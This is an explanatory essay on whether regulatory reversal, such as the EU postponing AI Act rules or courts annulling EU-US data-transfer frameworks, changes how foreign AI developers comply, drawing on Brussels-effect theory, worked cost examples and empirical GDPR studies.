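# Does regulatory reversal in one jurisdiction change how foreign AI developers comply?

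## Why a developer abroad might follow the strictest market's rules, and what instability changes

The Brussels effect is the tendency of European Union (EU) rules to shape products and business conduct outside the EU. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In the de facto Brussels effect, firms apply EU rules to customers outside the EU although no law there requires it. In the de jure Brussels effect, governments outside the EU copy EU rules into their own law. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes how the first can lead to the second, when exporters that have paid to adapt to an EU rule lobby their home governments to impose it on domestic competitors that avoided the expense.

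The mechanism is a wider version of what scholars of regulation call the "California effect" among American states. California is a large market with strict environmental and consumer rules. A manufacturer that sells there must meet them, and may find it cheaper to build everything to California's standard than to run two production lines.

Artificial intelligence looks like a natural next case. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or for medical devices, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Whether they apply the Act's requirements at home too, by building one product to the strictest rules, depends partly on how long they expect those requirements to last. That has become harder to predict because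 the EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026 and the United States repealed its own federal order on AI.

### Five conditions for a rule to travel

For Bradford, a large market's influence on an exporter depends on how much that exporter would lose by staying away. Her example is an EU directive on scrapped cars, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals. It had little effect on American car makers, who sold almost no cars in the EU, but a large effect on Korean and Japanese ones, who sold many. For digital firms the loss would be large. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, notes in Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) that Meta draws 22% of its revenue from Europe and Apple 24%. He adds that a maker of physical goods can ship them to another country, while an online service already reaches users nearly everywhere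 at almost no extra cost, so it cannot make up lost European revenue elsewhere.

A large market also needs regulatory capacity, by which Bradford means institutions with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that ignore them. It needs a preference for strict rules, because a firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets laxer ones too, and nobody has a reason to export a lax one. The rules must also apply to inelastic targets, meaning things that cannot move away. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of the products they buy, but capital can leave, as when a bank shifts its trading desk or a company lists its shares elsewhere.

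These four conditions explain why a foreign firm obeys EU rules in Europe, but not why it would obey them elsewhere. To explain that, Bradford adds non-divisibility, which means that the firm cannot split its product or conduct between markets, or would gain nothing by doing so. Sometimes the obstacle is legal, since two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another. It may be technical, as when engineers cannot separate European users' data from everyone else's. Often it is a matter of scale, since one production process costs less than two. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory" because it distinguishes firms that follow one rule globally from those that use laxer rules where they can.

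Instability affects three of the five conditions, leaving market size and the immobility of consumers unchanged. A rule that is strict now may lapse. A regulator that cannot keep to its own timetable, or cannot explain its own law, has less capacity than its staff and budget suggest. The saving from selling a single product in every market builds up over years, so it shrinks if the rule has few years left. Bradford expected the limits to the EU's regulatory power to come from inside the EU, though she had in mind a political backlash that would return powers to the member states.

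### Cost, reputation and the point where a product splits

A firm may follow the strictest market's rules everywhere because making one version of its product costs less than making two. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) illustrates this with a widget maker that has customers in two neighbouring countries. One country bans plastic widgets and requires steel. The other allows both, and its consumers will not pay extra for steel. The firm will sell steel in both countries only if running two production lines costs more than making steel widgets for everybody. Otherwise, it will sell steel in the first country and plastic in the second. Frankenreiter distinguishes this from voluntary compliance, where a firm offers the strict version abroad because customers will pay for it or because it improves the firm's image, and from governments copying other countries' laws.

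The distinction complicates the common picture of giant companies spreading EU rules. The cost of obeying a strict rule in lax markets grows with sales there, so Frankenreiter expects smaller firms, other things equal, to be more likely to standardise to cut costs. The article's data on the privacy policies of US websites cast doubt on how common cost-driven uniformity is.

A firm's motive for complying globally also affects what it does after a repeal. Frankenreiter notes that a firm can more easily revise that choice when circumstances change if treating customers differently is cheap. A firm that standardised to save money could return to the lax version everywhere once the rule is gone, but it would have to pay for a second changeover. Reputation is also a less dependable motive than it sounds. Meyers argues that a firm looks bad if it gives Europeans better protection and denies it to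 everyone else, but that extending an EU rule abroad can hurt its reputation when the rule annoys users or makes the service worse. Meta, for instance, has not taken its paid, ad-free version of Facebook and Instagram outside Europe.

The cost of keeping two versions of an AI system depends on how early in development they diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this split a fork. A rule about training data can force an early fork, where the developer has to collect different data and perhaps train a second model, and loses much of the benefit of scale. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine allows a late fork, because a line of text in the interface is enough. Tesla made a late fork when it used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe but not elsewhere. Adjusting a model after training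 falls between the two and costs far less than training a new one.

Their August 2022 report was a forecast, since the AI Act was still a proposal. The two researchers tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would have a de facto Brussels effect, above all on large US companies with high-risk systems. They thought the likely candidates were medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some biometric tools. They considered creditworthiness scoring and government uses less likely because those markets are more regional. They thought companies were most likely to apply the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity outside the EU. The proposal did not class foundation models, the large models from which developers build many products, as high-risk, but the researchers thought these too might see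 an effect. High-risk systems were expected to make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, put the added cost at 6–10% of investment in them, and a study for the Commission estimated up to 17%.

In their account, a de facto effect happens only if the EU passes a stricter law than other jurisdictions have, the firm stays in the EU market, and it sells one product everywhere instead of making a separate version for the EU. They leave out the possibility that the EU could later withdraw or postpone the law.

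### A firm's four choices

That account assumes that a firm which stays in the market complies. If firms can also break the rules, a foreign developer has four choices. It can sell one global version built to the strictest rules, as Apple did when it dropped its own iPhone connector worldwide in response to EU rules on common chargers. It can make a regional version, with a separate product, setting or document for the strict market only. It can withhold the product from that market, temporarily or permanently. Or it can sell there without complying and risk being penalized. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act threatened fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, so this last choice makes sense only if the firm thinks that enforcement is unlikely or distant.

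A developer can respond to each rule differently, for example by applying the strict market's record-keeping rules globally, showing a disclosure notice only in Europe, and holding back one feature altogether.

A possible repeal changes how a firm's options compare. A single global version that follows the rule has the largest sunk cost, meaning money the firm cannot recover if the rule is repealed. A regional version that splits off late in development is easy to discontinue. Withholding the product from the market has no sunk cost but gives up revenue every month. Non-compliance becomes more tempting if the firm expects the rule to be repealed before it is enforced.

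### Reversal is not the same as unclear interpretation

A regulatory reversal happens when legislators, regulators or courts repeal, annul, postpone or soften an adopted rule. Unclear interpretation is a separate problem, in which the rule stands but regulators have not said what it requires in a given case. Both leave a firm unsure what to do, and a company complaining of "regulatory uncertainty" may mean either.

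A reversal reduces what a firm must do, so a firm that waits for one may save the whole cost of complying. A clarification can make the rules stricter or looser than expected, so a firm that complies early may spend more than it needed to, or spend too little and then face a fine as well. A reversal also comes from a vote or a court judgment, which happens whether or not any particular firm has launched. A clarification often comes only after some firm has launched and a regulator has reacted, so if every firm waits, none of them learns what the rules require.

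Unclear rules and unstable rules are different problems, so evidence about one cannot settle the other. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the AI Act will probably have less influence abroad than the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the Act is procedural and open-ended. That argument concerns an unclear rule, and it would hold even if nobody had ever proposed postponing the Act. Most of the measured evidence on unstable rules comes from power plants whose owners knew quite well what the rule required but did not know whether it would survive. AI developers have faced both problems at once. By August 2025, Crum reports, the Commission was already considering a pause in the Act, whose implementing documents were unfinished.

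### Two worked examples

Suppose a developer can meet a strict rule either by redesigning its product once, at a cost of 40, and selling the result everywhere, or by keeping its ordinary product and maintaining a regional version for 10 a year. If legislators have the same chance, p, of repealing the rule each year, the rule lasts 1/p years on average, and the regional version costs an average of 10/p in total. The redesign is cheaper when 10/p is more than 40, which means when p is below 25%.

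With a 10% yearly chance of repeal, the rule lasts ten years on average, the regional version costs 100, and the redesign saves 60. With a 50% yearly chance, the rule lasts two years on average and the regional version costs 20. The strictness of the law and the size of the market are the same in both cases.

The break-even chance of repeal is the yearly cost of the regional version divided by the cost of the redesign. If complying meant an early fork, and the regional version cost 30 a year because the developer had to maintain a second model, the redesign would be cheaper at any yearly chance of repeal below 75%. A global version can therefore remain the cheaper choice despite considerable political doubt when the alternative is an early fork. Discounting favors the regional version. A firm that discounts future money at 5% a year would switch to it at a yearly chance of repeal of about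 21% instead of 25%.

The firm in this example gains nothing by waiting, because next year will be the same as this one. In a second example, which covers two years, the firm learns after the first year whether the rule has ended. Entering the strict market earns 50 a year. Complying costs 60 once, and selling the strict version abroad as well costs 10 a year while the rule stands. A firm that waits can enter in the second year without either cost if the rule has ended. If the rule is still there, entering that late would lose 20, so the firm stays out.

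| | Rule falls after year one | Rule stays |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 | 100 − 60 − 20 = 20 |
| Wait a year | 50 | 0 |

If the rule has probability q of being repealed, entering at once is worth 20 + 10q on average and waiting is worth 50q. Waiting is therefore better only if q is above 50%. If the firm cannot remove the strict design from its foreign products after a repeal, it keeps paying the 10, so entering is worth 20 whether or not the rule is repealed, and waiting is better if q is above 40%.

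Now suppose the market earns 100 a year. Entering at once brings 130 if the rule falls and 120 if it stays, while waiting brings 100 if the rule falls and 30 if it stays. Entering at once is better either way, so the chance of repeal no longer matters. On these figures, the same is true of any market that earns more than 70 a year, because the first year's earnings cover the 60 for compliance and the 10 for uniformity. A market that earns less than 40 a year is not worth entering unless the rule falls. Doubt about the rule's survival changes the decision only for markets that earn between 40 and 70 a year.

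With the same figures, an unclear rule discourages immediate entry less than a rule that may be repealed. Suppose the market again earns 50 and the rule will certainly stay, but compliance is equally likely to cost 30 or 90. Entering at once is worth 20 on average, as it would be with a known cost of 60. A firm that waits to learn the cost enters only if it is 30, makes 10 in that case, and so expects 5. The firm therefore has a clear reason to enter at once, whereas a 50% chance of repeal left it indifferent between entering and waiting. The result would change if a wrong guess about the rule also brought a large fine.

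### What firms have done when a rule was in doubt

The second example illustrates a well-established theory. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) cites the economists Ben Bernanke (1983) and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994), among others, for the prediction that firms delay irreversible investments under uncertainty. A firm that commits money today loses the chance to decide later with better information, and it should count that loss as a cost of investing. Dorsey cautions that much of this literature assumes a project's return varies randomly over time, with more variation causing more delay, whereas a threatened rule either takes effect or does not. A higher chance of repeal lowers the average value of compliance and also raises the value of waiting, so either effect could explain a study's finding of less investment.

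Dorsey's own test uses a 2005 US rule to cut sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants in 28 eastern states. Florida, Minnesota and Texas asked a court to exempt them, so their plants had more reason than others to doubt the rule would apply to them. Owners there installed fewer scrubbers, which are expensive and permanent, and more often bought low-sulphur coal or emission permits. In December 2008 the court exempted only Minnesota, and plants in Florida and Texas then became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. Dorsey puts the extra cost of the delay at $252 million. Plants in the three states had not behaved differently under earlier rules, which makes a lasting difference between them and other plants a less likely explanation, although other lawsuits threatened the whole rule at the same time. The plants that might have been exempted still complied, but in ways they could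 reverse, much as a developer does when it chooses a regional version over a redesign.

Settling early whether a rule will stand can make a more profitable firm more likely to leave a market and a less profitable one less likely to. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) gives an example. A plant expects $150 million in future profits, and a rule with an even chance of surviving in court would force it to spend $200 million. If the plant must decide whether to close before the judgment, its expected profit after compliance spending is $50 million, so it stays open. If the judgment comes first, it closes if the court upholds the rule, which happens half the time. A plant that expects only $50 million in profits closes if it must decide before the judgment, but only half the time if it can wait.

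They also estimated how likely plant owners thought it was that a real rule, the 2012 US standard for mercury and other toxic emissions, would be enforced. They did this by comparing plants under the rule with plants in states whose own mercury rules were hardly in doubt. The perceived chance of enforcement fell from 100% in 2012 to 43% in 2014, then returned to nearly 100% in 2015. The rule survived, but a court had struck down an earlier mercury rule in 2008, after some plants had already installed controls.

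Past reversals seem to have an effect of their own. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied US states that required utilities to use renewable energy. Firms invested less in new renewable plants in states that had passed and then repealed laws to restructure their electricity markets. Those repeals concerned a different policy, so investors were apparently judging how far to trust the state. This is weaker evidence than Dorsey's comparison, because states that repeal laws may also differ in other ways that deter investors.

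The main evidence against postponement comes from Germany. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) examines companies that made up 80% of German power generation when the future terms of the EU's emissions trading scheme were uncertain. The companies did not necessarily put off investing. The paper attributes this to their wish to secure resources that competitors might take, use resources they already had, and relieve pressure from outside institutions. The second worked example leaves out these reasons not to wait, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI, where a late product may lose its users to a rival. An expiry date can even lead firms to act sooner. Luming Chen, in a 2025 paper on US wind energy, argues that subsidies which lapse and return steer investors towards near-term incentives when they should plan for longer.

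How far this applies to AI depends on what compliance involves. Retraining a model is like installing a scrubber, in that the money can't be recovered. But much of what the AI Act requires, such as human oversight and monitoring after release, is partly paid for in salaries, which a firm can stop paying. Withholding a model from a market is also much easier to undo than closing a power plant. Both differences give a developer less reason to hesitate than a plant owner had.

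### Four predictions

Developers would still serve large markets under this reasoning. If a year's earnings in a market cover the cost of complying, the second example gives developers no reason to wait, however likely repeal is. If a developer permanently kept a major product out of Europe and cited unstable rules as the reason, that would be strong evidence against this reasoning.

Regional versions should replace global ones as doubts about a rule grow, starting with products whose versions diverge late in development. But firms also make regional versions under stable rules, when the strict version is unpopular or the split is cheap. A regional version is therefore evidence that doubt influenced the firm only if the firm used to apply the strict rule globally, or if it applies comparable rules globally when nobody expects them to be reversed.

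Developers will probably delay small or costly launches when a rule might be reversed. A minor feature that needs an expensive change would earn little relative to its compliance cost, and delaying it loses little. Developers would also delay these launches if the rule were unclear, and some launches would be late for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as translation or a shortage of computing power. Timing helps distinguish these causes, because a firm that was waiting for a reversal should launch soon after it happens.

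Compliance measures that a firm has already paid for should survive a reversal if they cost little to keep. A redesigned product or a finished set of documents has no running cost to save, and undoing the work would cost more money. Staff and procedures need funding every year, so a repeal should affect them quickly. A firm that keeps its safeguards after a repeal may also be complying with another jurisdiction's law or meeting its customers' demands, so a better test is whether firms pay to remove measures that cost nothing to keep.

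## The GDPR: lasting privacy rules and data-transfer rules that courts struck down

The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, is the standard example of an EU rule with effects abroad. Firms had good reason to expect it to last, because the EU had regulated personal data since a 1995 directive and the GDPR kept most of that directive's requirements. It also made those requirements much riskier to violate by raising the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before 2018, the maximum ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022).

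Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis before it collects or uses personal data. It can ask for consent or argue that its "legitimate interests" make the processing necessary, though regulators and courts may reject that argument. People can ask for a copy of their data, have it corrected, demand its deletion or take it to a competitor.

The GDPR was stable, but its scope was unclear. It covers foreign websites that target people in the EU, and regulators decide case by case whether a site does so, looking at its language, currency and marketing. Peukert and colleagues note that this left firms outside the EU with considerable doubt about whether the GDPR applied to them. The GDPR's early years therefore show how firms behave when a rule is clearly going to last but its scope is uncertain.

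### What Google, Facebook and Microsoft did in 2018

Google and Facebook announced new privacy terms in the spring of 2018 and gave essentially the same text to users in Europe and the United States. Frankenreiter found that more than 75% of each company's July 2018 policy had not been in its April version. Microsoft went further in one respect when Julie Brill, then its deputy general counsel, announced in May 2018 that it would extend the GDPR's central rights to its consumer customers worldwide, including the rights to see, correct and delete their data.

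One gap in Facebook's version of global compliance was facial recognition. Facebook said it would use the feature only if users turned it on. It did require users in the EU to opt in, but it turned the feature on automatically for many Americans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies that break their own privacy promises, and this broken promise was part of the conduct behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the agency in 2019.

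The other gap was in which company users contracted with. The GDPR covers data processing by a business established in the EU even when the user lives elsewhere. Users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East had their agreement with Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which gave them a claim to the GDPR's protection. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook moved these agreements to its American company. Frankenreiter reports that some commentators, Bradford among them, thought Facebook did this mainly to avoid European enforcement. The written policy for these users remained much the same as for Europeans, but European regulators could no longer enforce it for them. A firm can withdraw a voluntary promise of this kind without any change in the law.

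Other companies gave their American and European customers different privacy terms. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites on 22 May 2018 and left the American one unchanged. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, described GDPR rights at length on its German site, while its US policy stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2020. Pinterest published one policy for all users but listed certain rights that only European users could exercise.

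In April 2018 Airbnb's US policy offered all users the deletion of their personal data. In January 2019 Airbnb reworded the clause so that users could demand complete deletion only "in certain jurisdictions", although the GDPR had not changed in the meantime.

### How many firms followed

Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and had operators outside the EU. The other 336 were leading sites in Germany and Britain, which was still an EU member when the GDPR took effect. The GDPR applied to the second group, so its policies show how sites respond when they must comply.

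The GDPR led companies to rewrite both US and European privacy policies, but the European ones changed much more. Between April and July 2018, the average US policy grew by 16.7%, to 3,973 words, and the average European one by 59.6%. More than a third of the US sites added no new text, and only 66 of the 357 rewrote as much of their policy as Google and Facebook did. Of the 67 services in the sample with separate policies for Americans and Europeans, 33 added clearly more new text to the European one. Differences between the two groups of firms cannot explain that gap, because the same company wrote both policies.

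Longer policies do not necessarily give people more rights, so Frankenreiter also had a random sample of 246 policies read by hand and scored against nine GDPR requirements. Seven were rights that users have against the firm, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data. European sites met an average of 1.57 requirements in April 2018 and 6.13 in October. In October, the 150 US sites in the sample met an average of 2.98 for their European users and 1.23 for their American ones. Of these 150 sites, 52 met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, and ten did so for Americans.

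A firm may treat people better or worse than its privacy policy says. All the privacy professionals Frankenreiter asked dismissed the idea that firms quietly give everyone the rights their policies reserve for Europeans. The study also has no control group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced, so its evidence for causation is the timing of the changes and how closely they match the law's wording.

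Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler of New York University reached what sounds like the opposite result. In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview, they describe coding the privacy policies of 177 firms in the EU and the US before and after the GDPR took effect. Three quarters of the firms used the same policy for residents of both places. The strongest predictor of GDPR protections in a firm's American policy was a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that this may be because in-house lawyers in Europe tell their American colleagues that the GDPR matters.

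### Why 75% and "a small minority" can both be right

Davis and Marotta-Wurgler's 75% is the share of firms that post one document for both Americans and Europeans, while Frankenreiter's small minority is the share of US sites that promise Americans most of what the GDPR gives Europeans. A firm like Pinterest belongs in the 75% because it has a single policy, but it falls outside the minority because that policy reserves rights for Europeans.

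Frankenreiter's coders marked each requirement as met, not met, or met only for people in the EU. The last category raised a site's score for Europeans but not for Americans. Counting shared documents misses this difference, because a single policy can give Europeans more rights than Americans.

The share of firms that use one privacy policy in both Europe and America can be much larger than the share that comply with the GDPR globally. In an invented example of 100 firms, 25 have separate policies for Europe and America, 45 have one policy with a section for European residents only, 20 have one policy that gives few GDPR rights to anybody, and 10 have one policy that gives those rights to everybody. Here, 75% of the firms use one policy and 10% comply globally.

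Frankenreiter's sample shows a similar pattern. Of the 150 US sites, 58 treated Europeans better and 92, or 61%, treated the two groups alike. But only ten sites in the whole sample met more than half of the requirements for Americans, so at least 82 of those 92 met no more than half for either group. The samples also differ, because Frankenreiter started from the most popular sites in America, some of which had hardly any business in Europe, while Davis and Marotta-Wurgler compared firms' American-facing and European-facing websites.

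A de facto Brussels effect means that customers abroad get what the EU rule requires, and Frankenreiter's hand-coded scores come closer to measuring this. They show a real but weak effect, even for a rule that nobody expected to disappear. A shared policy with a clause for European residents is still a regional version, but one that splits from the common version very late. To offer it, a firm has to add a few lines of text and check where a person lives.

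The researchers also disagree about why firms standardise. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, consider their results consistent with firms standardising because different standards inside one firm are costly. They found no support for the idea that firms do it out of fear that a regulator might apply the American policy to a European. Frankenreiter examined which of the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies gave Americans and Europeans the same protection. If cost were the reason, sites with a larger share of European visitors should have been more likely to do so, and larger sites less likely. Instead, the share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everybody alike. The predicted probability that a shopping site would do so rose from about 23.5% at 22 million monthly visits to 40.2% at 113 million.

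Dating and adult sites were the most uniform, with a predicted 80.6% for a site of the smaller size. Their customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, so Frankenreiter thinks demand for privacy explains much of the pattern. The largest companies may also have hoped to persuade American politicians that a US privacy law was unnecessary. Seventy sites is a small sample for settling this. The two findings may also partly overlap, because firms with offices in Europe tend to be large.

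### What websites and companies did in practice

Peukert and colleagues studied what websites did rather than what they promised. When a web page loads, it usually contacts outside servers for advertisements, visitor statistics, videos and other material, and the owners of those servers can collect data about the visitor. The researchers took 33 snapshots of the outside domains contacted by 110,706 websites between May 2017 and November 2018. They sorted the sites by where the operator and the audience were. The GDPR does not apply if both are outside the EU, which was the case for 62% of the sites.

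| Website operator | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Immediately after 25 May 2018, websites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU also changed, though the GDPR did not require them to, but by less than a third as much as websites wholly inside the EU. By November 2018 they were contacting far more third-party domains than before the GDPR. Their use of third-party cookies also returned to its earlier level, until it fell on all groups of websites in October 2018, soon after Apple changed Safari to block tracking across sites. In the three groups that the GDPR covers, the decline in third-party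 cookies persisted.

The study has no comparison group, so it makes no strong causal claims. It does test one rival explanation, the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which broke in March 2018. Requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal.

Most of the change came from websites outside the global top 1,000, which does not fit the idea that a few giant companies carry EU rules abroad. Doubt about the law's reach may partly explain this. A small site that did not know whether the GDPR covered it could remove a few advertising services in May, see over the summer that no regulator was interested in it, and put them back. Peukert and colleagues did not test this, but it would account for both the early drop and the recovery. If so, some of what looks like a Brussels effect was a short-lived precaution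 by sites unsure whether the law applied to them.

*Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether companies also changed how they answered people who asked for copies of their own data. In the period leading up to the GDPR, volunteers in Canada and the EU sent requests to 35 multinational airlines and social media companies that operated in both places. The researchers compared the answers with those in similar studies from 2013. Compliance with Canadians' requests had improved, although Canada's federal privacy law had not changed, and the researchers think the Brussels effect is the likely cause.

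The 1995 directive had already given Europeans much the same right to their data, so Mahieu and colleagues conclude that the EU's new willingness to enforce that right changed companies' behaviour worldwide. If they are right, the EU could lose influence abroad by enforcing less, without repealing anything. Thirty-five companies in two industries are thin support for so general a conclusion, but the recovery that Peukert and colleagues found outside the EU is consistent with it, since no regulator could fine those websites.

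### The transfer rules that courts annulled twice

All of this research is about what happens when a rule is introduced. Rules were introduced and later struck down in another part of European privacy law, the restrictions on sending personal data out of the EU.

The 1995 directive allowed transfers of personal data out of the EU only to countries with an "adequate level of protection", and the GDPR kept the requirement. Once the European Commission issues an adequacy decision for a country, data can flow there freely. According to Mahieu and colleagues, Canada wrote its federal privacy law of 2000 partly to obtain such a decision, which it received in December 2001. Canada's law is an example of the de jure Brussels effect. The United States had no comparable general law, so the Commission and the US government agreed on a substitute, Safe Harbor. From 2000, American companies could certify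 that they followed a list of privacy principles, and European firms could then send them data.

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence services could read it. In October 2015 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down the Safe Harbor decision. The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016, and the court struck that down on 16 July 2020 (Wery, 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). As in 2015, it objected to the reach of American surveillance and the lack of effective remedies for Europeans.

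The third scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 10 July 2023. A day later, Wery (2023), in *Voici pourquoi le mécanisme de transfert des données vers les USA*, predicted that it would be annulled. It was still in force in September 2025, when the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

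In mid-2026 a US Supreme Court ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, raised new doubt about the framework. It concerned the independence of the FTC, the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the FTC may no longer be independent, which undermines a condition for the transfers. Schrems then announced a lawsuit, according to Rath (2026) in *Datentransfers in die USA*. At a conference in November 2026, the American director of the framework and a senior Commission official each said that the ruling does not threaten the framework's core functions, as Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

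From October 2015 to December 2026, transatlantic firms had no valid framework for about nine months and then for three years, roughly a third of the period. The General Court held even the Commission liable for a transfer made in 2022, between the second and third frameworks, through the "sign in with Facebook" button on one of the Commission's own websites (Wery, 2025, *L'arroseur arrosé*).

Unlike the repeals in the worked examples above, the annulments of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield made the law stricter, because both were permissions. A firm that expects to lose a permission has a reason to prepare early instead of waiting.

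### Contract clauses and European storage

The cheapest way for firms to prepare for the annulment of a framework was to sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, in which the foreign recipient of the data promises to protect it to European standards. Firms can use the clauses whether or not an adequacy decision exists. In its 2020 judgment, the Court of Justice upheld the clauses but required exporters to check whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to keep its promises. If it does not, the exporter must add safeguards, such as encryption, or stop the transfer. The clauses therefore gave firms a legal basis for transfers after a framework was annulled, but the problems in foreign law that led to the annulment could still block those transfers.

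Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, relied on the clauses after 2020. In its annual report filed in February 2022, it warned investors that without a new framework, and without the clauses, it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe, but it stayed. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission ruled that the clauses and Meta's extra safeguards had not solved the problem of American surveillance. It fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to that time, and ordered it to suspend the transfers within about five months. The Data Privacy Framework took effect in July, before the deadline. Meta kept its single worldwide system throughout and never had to stop the transfers.

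Microsoft prepared for annulment by building cloud services in Europe. In November 2015, five weeks after the Safe Harbor judgment, it announced a German cloud service in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom would control access to customers' data. Five weeks is too short to design such a service, so the judgment cannot have prompted it. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had already made German customers wary. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018 and closed it in 2021. By then it had announced a successor, the EU Data Boundary, under which it stores and processes European customers' data for its main cloud services within the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. It completed the project in February 2025.

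AI developers have adopted the same approach on a smaller scale. OpenAI began offering European data storage to business and education customers and to software developers in February 2025, when the Data Privacy Framework was in force and no law required it. European storage therefore still attracts customers even when transfers are permitted. Public bodies and banks often ask for it in their contracts, and rival European providers advertise it, so a firm might build it for reasons unrelated to the Schrems rulings.

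European storage is a regional version. Microsoft did not move American customers' data to Dublin, and doing so would have helped nobody, because the rule is meant to keep Europeans' data away from American authorities. Because transfer rules govern where data is held, they give a firm little to extend to the rest of the world. The nearest thing to a global version would be encryption that prevents the provider from reading anyone's data, but many cloud and AI services cannot use it because they have to process what customers send them.

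European storage is weak evidence that instability turns global versions into regional ones, because firms would have answered a stable ban on transfers with regional storage too. Still, for fifteen years under Safe Harbor a company could certify itself and run one system for everybody, and separate European systems became a major product only after that permission came into doubt. Bradford had cited data that engineers cannot separate as an example of non-divisibility, but Microsoft managed to separate much of that data once it had enough reason to pay for the work.

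The more likely a data-transfer framework is to be annulled, the more a firm gains from storing data in Europe. Suppose annulment would cost an unprepared firm 100 in fines, legal work and hurried changes. European storage is then worth up to 15 a year as insurance if the yearly chance of annulment is 15%, and up to 30 if it is 30%. A rising chance of repeal also favoured the regional version in the earlier redesign example, but here the rule that could be annulled is the lenient one.

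Storage in Europe does not remove all legal risk either. American law can oblige an American company to hand over data that it keeps abroad. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee such data would never reach the US authorities without French approval. European storage reduces the number of transfers a court could object to, but a firm's European customers still depend partly on decisions made in Washington.

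### The proposal to loosen the GDPR for AI training

The GDPR itself may now become less strict. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act. The Commission presented it as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The EU dealt with the AI Act amendments separately, and they became law in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

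The GDPR's privacy rules matter to AI developers mainly because training a model on personal data requires a legal basis. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it about identifiable people, and a developer cannot ask each of them for consent. Many developers therefore rely on another legal basis, legitimate interests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that this can be lawful if the developer has a legitimate aim, needs the data to achieve it and does not override the interests of the people concerned. Each developer must make this assessment itself, and each national regulator can disagree with the result.

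The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would add an article to the GDPR stating that developers may process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests, when they build or operate an AI system or model. Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) points out that providers already often train on that basis and that the article would settle a legal dispute. People would keep their right to object, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), who calls the legal basis shaky.

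The Council rejected the Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, could fall outside the GDPR. It kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation instead, as White also reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany was unhappy with the cookie rules and had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand.

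None of this is law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and Parliament, Council and Commission can't begin negotiating until then. In early October, the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

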